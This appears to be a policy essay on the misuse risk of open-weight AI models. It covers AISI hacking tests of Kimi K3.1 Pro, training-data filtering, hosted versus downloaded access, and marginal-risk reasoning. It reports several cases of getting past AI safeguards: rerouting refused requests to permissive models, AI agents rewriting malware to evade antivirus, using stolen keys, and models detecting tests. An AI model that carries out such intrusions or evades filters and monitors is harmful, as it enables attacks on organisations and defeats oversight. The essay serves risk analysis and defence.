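K3.1 Pro's academic scores barely changed, while its coding and security scores rose sharply. It had not learned many more facts but had become much better at carrying out tasks, and its hacking improved even though Moonshot had removed the hacking data. One would expect this if much of the skill needed for an attack is general skill at getting things done on a computer.

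### The UK test in December 2026

On 8 December, AISI reported from its own tests, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on the institute's three new cyber ranges. Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's strongest model, but it represented the frontier of closed models at that time. The result fits AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks.

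Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that both models used the same agent software, with a standard set of security tools and no internet connection. AISI tested Kimi as offered through Moonshot's own service, and Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled. Each attempt could use up to 200 million tokens, twice the limit in the July test of K3.

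The first range, Doing Life, represents a small company that has followed basic security advice. The company runs antivirus software on every machine, blocks weaker login methods, and digitally signs its network traffic. The model starts inside the network, as if an attacker had already got in, and must complete 23 steps.

Doing Life Advanced is harder because the model starts outside with no passwords. Its only way in is a website that the designers deliberately left vulnerable. The machines behind the website run up-to-date software, and the accounts on them have limited permissions.

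Zero Energy, the hardest range, has no planted route. Security reviewers examined it and knew of no way to break in, so a model has to discover one.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 complete; average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 complete; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 complete | none complete; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
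| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 complete | 0 of 12 complete |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. At the 95% confidence level, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%. On Zero Energy, a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would have about a 7% chance of failing all 12. Faisal reports that AISI itself warned that the test could have missed modest differences.

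Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that AISI did not have to trick or modify it. Anyone with the weights can remove safeguards trained into a model, but in this case there were none to remove. Moonshot had relied on filtering its training data, and the model would use whatever ability remained.

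Each successful attack cost about $42 in model usage fees, not counting failed attempts. If failed attempts cost the same, ten attempts on Doing Life would have cost $420, or $140 for each of the three successes, and the single success on the advanced version would have cost $420. These sums are small compared with the cost of 20 hours of a human expert's time, the estimate for the easier range that K3 faced in July.

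As in July, no staff or automated systems defended the networks against the intrusion. The model was not penalized for triggering alerts. Both Doing Life ranges contained planted attack paths, and none of the three networks used cloud services, which many companies depend on. Martin quotes AISI's caution that success on the ranges doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network.

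Results on the hardest range also show that K3.1 Pro was well behind the best closed models by then. Faisal notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy in every run they completed.

### What the December test says about filtering

The AISI results show that Moonshot's filtering clearly failed to keep a dangerous ability out of a published model. K3.1 Pro could still break into a small company network with basic protections, at least when nobody was watching.

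The results don't show how much the filtering achieved, because AISI did not test the unfiltered version. If that version would have completed four in ten attacks on Doing Life, the filter hardly mattered. If it would have completed nine in ten, or broken into Zero Energy, the filter made the model considerably less dangerous.

Moonshot's in-house comparison can't fill this gap, because it tested whether the model could write an exploit for a particular flaw, a skill that AISI's ranges did not test separately. An attack on a network also involves finding passwords, moving between machines and avoiding antivirus software. The filter could have affected those skills more than exploit writing, or less.

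K3's July results cannot replace the missing comparison either. K3 completed one attack in ten on an easier network with half the token budget, so K3.1 Pro has almost certainly improved on it. But K3.1 Pro also had far more training, so comparing the two models' scores cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of the filter.

Moonshot could settle the question by letting AISI run both versions on the same ranges. Reliably telling a 50% success rate from a 30% one would take about 93 attempts with each version, which would cost around $8,000 at $42 an attempt. Failed attempts may cost more than successful ones, but even several times that amount would be tiny compared with the cost of training the model.

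AISI's figures may also understate what K3.1 Pro can do once others modify it, because the institute tested the model as released. Filtering removes examples from the training data, but nothing prevents someone who has the weights from training the model on similar ones. Moonshot's published comparison covers only the model's scores at release, not how well the filtering holds up after further training.

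### Small models and narrow tasks

A company that sorts support tickets doesn't need a model that can carry out a 23-step attack, and a small model probably couldn't carry one out. Unreliable models struggle with long attacks for the same reason they struggle with long coding jobs. If every step had to go right the first time, a model with a 95% chance of success at each step would complete the attack 31% of the time, close to Kimi's rate on Doing Life. A model with a 90% chance at each step would complete it 9% of the time, and one with an 80% chance 0.6% of the time, though retries would narrow these differences.

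A model like Nemotron 3 Ultra, which scored zero on Amazon's test of very long tasks, probably could not finish a long break-in. A small model can still help with short tasks, such as writing a convincing scam email, but so can almost any writing tool.

A low price is a less reliable sign of low risk than a small size. Franzen reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, from DeepSeek's low-priced Flash line, scored 57% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index. That is seven points behind K3.1 Pro and 16 points ahead of K3, both of which cost far more to use.

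A business with only simple work could get much of the saving from models that pose little risk of serious hacking. If companies used open-weight models only for simple work, that would weaken the third premise. But much of the growth in spending in 2026 came from customers who gave Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 long agent tasks, and the legal software company Harvey restored its profit margin by building on K3. Large models bring in this revenue, and the reliability they must have for this work also makes them useful for attacks.

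Fine-tuning a large model for a narrow job doesn't change this. A company might train its own copy of K3 to do nothing but review contracts, but an attacker would download the original general model that Moonshot published.

### Why dangerous biology is easier to leave out

The biology that would help someone make a weapon consists largely of specialised facts and laboratory methods. These appear in a small share of a model's training documents, and a model can summarise calls, process invoices or write software without them. Removing them would therefore make little difference to most business customers, such as AT&T, though a drug company might miss them. Removing everything that helps a model hack, however, would also remove most of what makes it a good programmer.

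The most thorough public test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance*, a paper that Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues published in August 2025. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their filter flagged documents containing listed terms associated with biological threats. They then used a small model to select which flagged documents to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

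The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, but O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities. More importantly, the filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This was more than ten times the resistance of existing methods that train a finished model to forget or refuse.

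The filtered models could still use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues supplied it along with a question, for example through a search tool. Filtering is therefore most effective against someone who doesn't have the relevant documents or know which ones to look for. A capable model could still explain the documents to someone who has them.

It's also uncertain how the method would work on a model the size of Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many weights and might work out some of the missing knowledge from the biology that remains. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford found encouraging evidence on this point in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026). They used ordinary medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual passages of text as well as whole documents.

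Filtering became more effective as the models tested grew larger. With passages removed, the largest model learned medicine so slowly that it would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing to match an unfiltered one. But that model was far smaller than K3, and medicine is a broader subject than biological weapons, so filtering out biological weapons material from a model of K3's size may have a larger or smaller effect.

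Anthropic found a much smaller effect in an experiment it described in August 2025. Filtering out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The effect of filtering evidently depends heavily on how much the developer removes and how good the model would have been without filtering.

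Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI filtered some dangerous material out of the training data, but assumed that someone would try to undo the model's safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible on biological threats, with access to web search, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking.

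Both versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. The biology version was at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. The company had an obvious interest in getting these results, although three outside groups of experts reviewed its method.

The design addresses a gap in AISI's test of K3.1 Pro by measuring what a determined user could modify the model to do. But the reassuring result applies only to gpt-oss. A developer that repeated the test today with a model as capable as K3.1 Pro could get a very different result, particularly for hacking.

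### Whether the biological knowledge helps a beginner

Good answers to biology questions don't necessarily help someone succeed in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested this directly. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of physical tasks that together represent a procedure for producing a virus. They were randomly assigned to a group that could use AI models or one that could use only the internet.

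Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but even that fell just short of statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues combined the results across tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have modestly reduced success or greatly increased it. So few people finished the core set of tasks that the trial could not have reliably detected even a doubling of the completion rate. Detecting a doubling would have required about 320 people in each group.

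The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, and that hands-on skill was still a serious obstacle. It is much weaker evidence about people who already have laboratory training. The models were also well over a year old by December 2026, so the trial can't rule out a larger benefit from current ones.

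## Whom hosted access holds back, and whether price is the reason

The argument's fourth premise is that hosted access holds back some people whom a downloadable model would not. Price, the most obvious barrier, stops fewer attackers than one might expect, because the attacks with the largest payoffs need little computing power and many attackers use an account that somebody else pays for.

### The barriers an account creates

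Hosted access can hold someone back in five ways. The customer has to pay. Opening an account usually requires an email address, phone number or payment card, which investigators can trace. The model or a filter may refuse a harmful request. The operator may notice a suspicious pattern and ban the account. The operator may also not serve the customer's country, or may reserve a model for customers it has vetted.

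| Barrier | Closed developer | Host of an open-weight model | Download on a rented machine | Download on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | price per token | price per token | hourly rent | hardware and electricity |
| Identity and payment | yes | yes | yes, with the cloud company | no |
| Refusals and filters | both | any refusals in the weights, plus filters if the host adds them | any refusals in the weights, which the user can remove | same as on a rented machine |
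| Monitoring and bans | yes | if the host chooses | limited | no |
| Exclusion by country or customer | common | if the host chooses | if the cloud company chooses | no |

A person who runs a downloaded model on a rented machine still gives the cloud company their payment details. The company can end the rental if someone complains, but it doesn't normally see what the customer asks the model.

Account details can help identify attackers because attackers reuse them. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned for helping with phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files). At least one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

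The strictest exclusions apply to the most capable models. Anthropic does not offer Mythos 5 to the general public, and in June 2026 the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, Martin reports. In December Anthropic said it would block every customer from using Claude to work on breaking encryption, a rule nobody can apply to a model people have already downloaded.

### When a lower price matters

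A simple rule shows which of these barriers matters for a given attack. An attacker who wants money goes ahead when:

chance of success × payoff > cost of running the model + expected cost of being blocked or identified

The last term is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what the attacker would lose. A scammer may lose the price of a new account, while a member of an extortion gang may face years in prison. Refusals and filters affect the other side of the rule by lowering the chance of success.

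In the first of two hypothetical attacks with invented numbers, a scammer uses a model to chat with a million people, and each conversation takes 8,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the list prices of both Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed GPT-6.2 Sol, each conversation costs 3.6 cents. One person in 10,000 falls for the scam and loses $300. The scammer also expects to spend $5,000 replacing banned accounts.

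In the second, a gang tries to steal one company's data and demands $2 million to keep it private. The gang has a 2% chance of getting paid. It spends $1,000 on tokens, which is generous given that AISI's successful test attacks cost about $42 each. It also thinks there is a 5% chance that the model's operator will identify it. It would pay $600,000 to avoid being identified, so the expected cost of that risk is $30,000.

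| | Scam on a million people | One large extortion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected takings | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of running the model | $36,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected cost of being blocked or identified | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected profit | −$11,000 | $9,000 |
| Expected profit if tokens cost a tenth as much | $21,400 | $9,900 |
| The same, if being blocked or identified also costs twice as much | $16,400 | −$20,100 |

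The price cut turns the scam from a loss into a profit, but it adds only $900 to the profit from the extortion, which was worth attempting anyway. Better monitoring makes the gang give up the extortion, while the scammer continues with a somewhat smaller profit.

A tenfold cut in token prices changes an attacker's decision only if the expected takings fall between the new total cost and the old one. That range is $8,600 to $41,000 for the scam but only $30,100 to $31,000 for the extortion, so very few extortion plans would fall inside it. This difference doesn't depend much on the exact figures, because tokens make up most of the scammer's costs and almost none of the gang's.

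Even the scammer doesn't need open weights to get a lower price. The same million conversations would cost $1,800 on GPT-6 Luna, a small closed model, and $540 with the cheapest host of gpt-oss-120b. The $1,260 difference is less than the $5,000 the scammer would spend replacing accounts. If both models are good enough, running gpt-oss-120b privately helps the scammer mainly by avoiding account bans.

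The rule also leaves out wages, which can be the largest cost of an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company found between December 2025 and August 2026, argues that AI reduces the skill and labour each attack needs and leaves the payoffs about the same. Criminals can then profit from targets that were not worth the trouble before. A model that does a week of a skilled hacker's work saves a gang thousands of dollars at almost any token price.

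### Attackers who use somebody else's account

Price holds back even fewer people because some people steal access. According to Anthropic, criminals who steal the digital keys to a company's AI account can sell the keys and run their own attacks at the company's expense, and investigators who trace the activity will find the company first.

*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a tool that automates this. The security firm Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and the tool's operators sent it their full instructions. They wanted the model to look for new targets, break in, steal data and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them from people looking for usable models or trying stolen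 keys.

Some attackers can use free accounts instead of stealing access. Anthropic banned an Iranian operator who had built malware using free Claude accounts spread across 16 single-user organisations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes software that opens accounts automatically, uses up their free trials and moves on to new ones.

Attackers can lose stolen or free access, because the owner of a stolen key can cancel it after seeing the bill and an operator can close a trial account. A model on the attacker's own machine keeps working, so the main benefit of a download for these attackers is that they can stop looking for new accounts.

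### Small criminals and organised gangs

Small-time criminals have the least money and skill, so one would expect price and refusals to hold them back most. Many buy a ready-made service instead of running a model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) found a maturing underground market in AI tools, nearly all of them advertised as helping with phishing. Some sellers offer a free version with advertisements and charge a subscription for more features.

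The seller of one such product, Xanthorox, advertised it as a private, self-hosted AI. Google found that it actually ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Buyers who believed the advertisement were therefore sending their plans to companies that could read them. The seller evidently expected criminals to want a model nobody could monitor, but found it easier to trick commercial models that were supervised.

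Anthropic reports that in spring 2026 a French-speaking activist, working alone, used Claude to attack 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14 of them. The activist then published a search tool that let anyone look up by name people linked to a political movement. The activist used stolen keys for the month-long campaign, so neither the price of access nor the need for an account in one's own name prevented it.

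The largest scam in Anthropic's account resembles the worked example. A Chinese company built more than 20 dating apps and filled them mostly with invented people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, or roughly 94 each. If a message cost one cent, the company spent about 94 cents on each person. The company used Claude for the conversations and a smaller model from another developer for short reply suggestions, a division of work much like AT&T's.

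Claude almost never refused to play these characters. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed that the company was deceiving its customers. The pattern showed up only across thousands of conversations. An operator can see all of them, but refusals built into a model's weights can respond only to the conversation at hand.

Organised gangs can afford the best model. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group, which steals data and demands payment not to release it, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Strict limits on who could use a model, rather than its price, held back another gang. That gang had tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one company's data, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Anthropic says the gang wanted an unreleased Claude model and that every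 attempt failed.

Gangs also leave traces on several services at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate the police. OpenAI started investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which scammers posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia and combined an automated chatbot with messages they produced by hand.

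### States

A government can afford any model on the market. Anthropic doesn't offer its services in many of the states that attack American and European networks, but their operators get around that with resellers and rented servers abroad. Hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian intelligence used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected their malware, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer detected it.

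A state that uses a hosted model risks revealing its secrets to the provider. In 2025 an Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a program and pasted in the internet address of the server that controlled its malware, and the encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used this information to disrupt the group's wider campaign. Google would not have received it if the group had run a model on its own machine.

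Influence campaigns carry the same risk. Anthropic describes nine and notes that it can sometimes see a campaign while its organisers are still preparing it. One Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce daily pro-Russian material for a local radio station. Anthropic removed the account after a tip from outside investigators and concluded that the Russian state was directing the operation. A small open-weight model can easily write slanted news scripts, so the operator could have done this part of the work without a Claude account.

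Bans often delay a state only briefly. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Alibaba is a company with a large budget, and a determined intelligence service could presumably switch accounts as quickly.

### People who want to cause mass harm

The rule about profit doesn't apply to someone who wants to kill many people. No plausible token price would deter them, and the threat of prison might not either. The operator of a hosted model can still block the request, or notice it and alert the authorities before the attack.

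The closest public evidence comes from five biological cases in Anthropic's account. They involve working scientists whom Anthropic does not accuse of intending harm. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters block that subject on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest models, and Anthropic estimates that these provided mostly clerical help.

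In another case, a filter blocked a request involving a grant application for work that could have made a virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the platform's developer regained access within days. The developer then changed the software so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies.

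A filter on one model doesn't stop people who can use a more permissive model for the same job. If every capable model has an operator, the operators can share information to close this gap, as Anthropic tried to do by warning other laboratories, but they can't close it if a capable model can be downloaded without safeguards.

Filters also have trouble detecting intent. Claude Opus 5 helped draft a complete research proposal on poxviruses in about an hour, and the filter didn't block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic concludes that filters alone can't separate good uses from bad in advanced biology, and that developers should offer the strongest abilities only to users they have verified. The company sells such verified access, so it stands to gain from this conclusion, but its evidence includes several failures of its own safeguards.

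It also observes that people who openly state a harmful purpose are usually not very sophisticated. Monitoring is therefore most likely to catch an amateur who asks directly for help with a weapon, and least likely to catch a trained scientist with a plausible project. Hands-on laboratory skill was also still a serious obstacle for amateurs in the 2025 trial with beginners.

### Why misuse of downloaded models is hard to see

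Far fewer public reports describe misuse of open-weight models. In the best-known case, from June 2025, the Russian government-backed group APT28 used new malware against Ukraine. The malware sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and used the answers to collect documents from the victim's computer. It was the first time Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

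APT28 could have run the model privately, but its malware used a copy hosted by Hugging Face, probably with stolen access keys. People often cite the case as misuse of an open-weight model, which it is, but it doesn't show what people do with models they download.

In 2026, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform uses a model on the government's own computers to write reports on individual phone users. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped the design work, but it could not shut down the platform. A Chinese military researcher also connected software for choosing air-defence targets to a model on an internal network that year. Anthropic doesn't name either local model, but both were very probably open-weight, because the leading closed developers do not give customers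 their weights.

Anthropic found out about both only because the people involved also used Claude. Symantec found the hijacking tool because the tool's operators contacted a decoy. An attacker who uses only a private copy of a model has no contact with a company that could report the misuse, although traces may turn up later on a victim's network or a seized computer.

The published record is therefore a poor guide to how often each kind of model is misused:

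ratio of reported cases = ratio of actual cases × ratio of detection rates

Suppose attackers misuse hosted models 100 times and downloaded models 100 times. If investigators find half of the hosted cases and 2% of the downloaded ones, they will report 50 hosted cases and two downloaded ones. They would report the same ratio if they were equally good at finding both kinds and hosted misuse were 25 times as common.

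Investigators who find the result of an attack may still not know which AI model the attackers used. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown software flaw on a large scale. Google was convinced by the style of the code, which included an invented severity score, that the criminals had used an AI model to help write it. Google did not think the model was Gemini but could not name it.

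Some evidence suggests that the hidden total is not very large. Criminals work hard to steal access to closed models, and they would have less reason to do so if a free download worked equally well for them. But most of that evidence predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November 2026, and the best downloadable models before then were considerably weaker at hacking.

### Hosted does not mean supervised

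The fourth premise holds only if someone monitors how hosted models are used, which isn't always the case. AISI ran its December tests of K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service, and any filters there evidently did not prevent the attempted break-ins. The tests don't show whether Moonshot would have banned an ordinary customer who did the same thing.

A business can also become a host by accident. Markovic lists self-hosted models left open to the internet and hastily built test systems among the hijackers' targets. A firm that moves its work to its own server to save money and forgets to secure the server gives strangers a free, unmonitored model. Investigators who trace an attack by those strangers will then find the firm.

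Supervision of closed models also varies. The virology platform accessed Claude through a service that keeps no record of users' requests. Ordinary businesses want such services to protect confidential data, but an operator without records is much less likely to notice a pattern across many requests.

### Hosts as a point of control

The largest open-weight models are hard to run privately, which gives hosts and cloud companies a chance to intervene. An Nvidia B200 chip has about 180 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights need at least nine chips, which in practice means two servers with eight chips each. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip per hour, the two servers would cost $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day.

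A gang that hopes for $2 million can afford to rent cloud servers and run a model itself, but it has to give the cloud company some form of payment, and false or stolen details can attract attention. An attacker with little money has a strong reason to pay a host by the token instead. Price therefore pushes the poorest attackers towards a company that could read their requests.

This applies only to very large models. The Qwen model that APT28 used has 32 billion weights, and one good workstation can run a compressed version of it. As smaller models improve, fewer attackers will need to rent anything.

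Hosts would also have to share what they know about the customers they ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the attackers OpenAI bans increasingly use several models, so each company sees only part of what they are doing. Moonshot could make monitoring a condition of the agreement that its licence already requires large hosts of K3 to sign. The conditions it has published so far are commercial. Governments could also require checks by law.

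Without such a requirement, competition discourages low-priced hosts from hiring investigators. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI fund their teams of investigators from businesses that charge well above computing costs for their best models. A host that sells gpt-oss-120b for a few cents per million tokens has little money left to hire investigators, and if it raises its price to do so, customers can switch to a host that hasn't.

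## What a download adds to the tools attackers already have

The argument's fifth premise is that a download gives people held back by hosted access something they did not already have. But attackers who already have stolen accounts, for example, may gain little.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, assess such claims by estimating a release's marginal risk, which is a subtraction:

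marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

Suppose criminals use a newly published model in 200 successful attacks in a year, and 150 of those would have succeeded anyway with a stolen key or a hired hacker. The release added the other 50, so counting all 200 would overstate its harm fourfold. Dismissing the harm because criminals have other tools would leave out those 50 attacks.

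Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating marginal risk, based on how security specialists analyse threats. They checked seven earlier misuse studies, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, against these steps and judged six incomplete. A study can show that an open-weight model gives dangerous answers without showing whether publishing the model did extra harm.

### The six steps applied to a small company

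AISI's December tests suggest a case to try the steps on: an open-weight model that can attack a small company's network.

The analysis starts with the threat, including who the attacker is and how much they can spend. Suppose a criminal with modest computing skills has bought the stolen password of an employee at a 60-person company, and wants to lock the company's files and demand $50,000 to release them. The company has antivirus software on every machine but nobody watching the network at night. A government agency or an experienced gang would need a separate analysis, because they could do most of this without the model.

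The existing risk is what this criminal could do without the download. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites Verizon's 2025 figures, which show that attackers exploited a software flaw in 20% of breaches, misused login details in 22% and used phishing in 16%. None of these methods requires AI. Closed models also already help some attackers. Lawfare describes a report by OALABS Research on a single hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks.

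Existing defences come third. Security teams usually rely on several layers, so an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. The company in this example has few layers, and Kimi K3.1 Pro got around antivirus software in AISI's tests. A better-staffed company might notice the intrusion and cut it off. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks attacks by the latest closed models would probably be detectable, but an overnight alert is little use to a company where nobody reads it until morning.

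One can look for evidence of marginal risk only after that. The evidence of ability is fairly strong, since K3.1 Pro completed some attacks on a network much like this one without human help. In June, Lawfare judged that open-weight models sped up expert attackers but could not run whole campaigns on request. They have since come closer to doing so, at least on simulated networks.

Evidence of actual harm is much thinner. Martin (2026) reported on 3 November, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that AI was uncovering far more software flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit them. This is mildly reassuring about earlier open-weight models, but it is too early to show the effect of K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in the same month.

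The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. The company could pay someone to run the same model against its own network before an attacker does. Ten attempts would cost a few hundred dollars in model fees, and the company could then close the routes that worked, provided it had someone able to do the repairs.

The assumptions behind this conclusion include that the criminal already has a way in, that nobody responds to alerts, and that results from ten attempts on a simulated network carry over to real ones. The conclusion also depends on how many criminals have a password and a motive but lack the skill to complete the attack, and there is no good estimate of that number. The download clearly helps such a person, but nobody knows how much harm this causes across all small companies.

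Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases. They found considerable marginal risk from open image models, which made it easy for people without special skills to create sexual images of a particular person without consent. They judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had free tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes. There was also no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model this way.

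The judgement about software flaws was based on the models of early 2024. It also relied on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. All three now need rechecking.

### Which baseline to use

The marginal risk of a release depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. K3.1 Pro adds a great deal compared with a world without language models, and less compared with K3. It adds little new ability compared with Claude Mythos 5, but anyone can use it without supervision.

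Kapoor and colleagues accept that analysts may use different baselines, including a restricted release of the same model. They warn against assuming that restricted access is safe, because the safeguards on hosted models also fail. The fair comparison is between a downloadable model and hosted access as it works in practice, including access through stolen keys.

A baseline set at the last open-weight model moves with every release. People may choose it because everyone already has that model and nobody can withdraw it. The table shows what can happen, using invented numbers for successful attacks on small companies.

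| | Attacks per year | Increase since the last release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open-weight model | 1,000 | | |
| Release A | 1,090 | 9% | 9% |
| Release B | 1,190 | 9% | 19% |
| Release C | 1,300 | 9% | 30% |
| Release D | 1,420 | 9% | 42% |
| Release E | 1,550 | 9% | 55% |

A reviewer who approved any release that added less than 10% would approve all five, and attacks would rise by more than half. If the reviewer instead used a fixed baseline and a limit of 25%, they would stop at release C.

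Comparing a release with the closed frontier, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, has the same weakness. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier. Models that always trailed it by a few months would never qualify for that testing, however dangerous AI models in general became.

A fixed baseline can mislead too. When a developer is deciding whether to publish release E, nobody can withdraw releases A to D. Blocking E would prevent 130 attacks a year, although the total increase since the start is 550. The previous release is therefore the right baseline for deciding about E alone, while the fixed baseline is better for choosing a policy for the whole series.

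Developers can also reply that holding back a model would change little, because a rival would publish something similar. Recent events partly support this. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, partly to give defenders a head start. Less than a month later, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step attack in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. In June, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* extended the argument to models anyone can download.

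The strength of this reply depends on how soon a rival would publish an equally capable model. Using the same invented numbers, holding back release E would prevent about 33 attacks (a quarter of the yearly 130) if the rival published three months later, and 260 if the rival needed two years. Holding a model back prevents the fewest attacks when several developers are close together in capability, as Moonshot and DeepSeek seem to be.

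But every developer can reply that the others would publish anyway. If each one publishes for that reason, all five releases go ahead, even though any delay they agreed on would prevent attacks. The reply is right about what one company can achieve alone, but it doesn't show that the releases are harmless.

Even with the right baseline, a comparison on the day of release can miss later harm. Other people may fine-tune the model or build better attack software around it. The *Framework* adds that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and it proposes triggers for new evaluations to measure what has changed. These evaluations could warn defenders and inform the decision about the next model, but the developer couldn't recall the one already published.

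### How AISI measured the lag

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders some warning of what attackers will soon be able to download.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. AISI tested two leading open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. For each, it looked for an earlier closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between the two release dates.

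AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Eighteen of the tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, and eight called for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, the simulated company network it used for Kimi K3.

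| Model | Lag on short tasks | Lag on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months (level with Claude Opus 4.6) | just under 7 months (level with Claude Opus 4.5) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months (level with Claude Opus 4.5) | more than 7 months (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

The published estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag comes from GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. AISI treats the result on the simulated network as weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer networks than short tasks. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

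AISI thinks its method slightly understates what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to improve their performance, for example by tuning the prompts or the software around the model. An attacker with the weights can do both and can also fine-tune the model, so a skilled attacker might reach a given level of capability somewhat sooner than the estimate implies.

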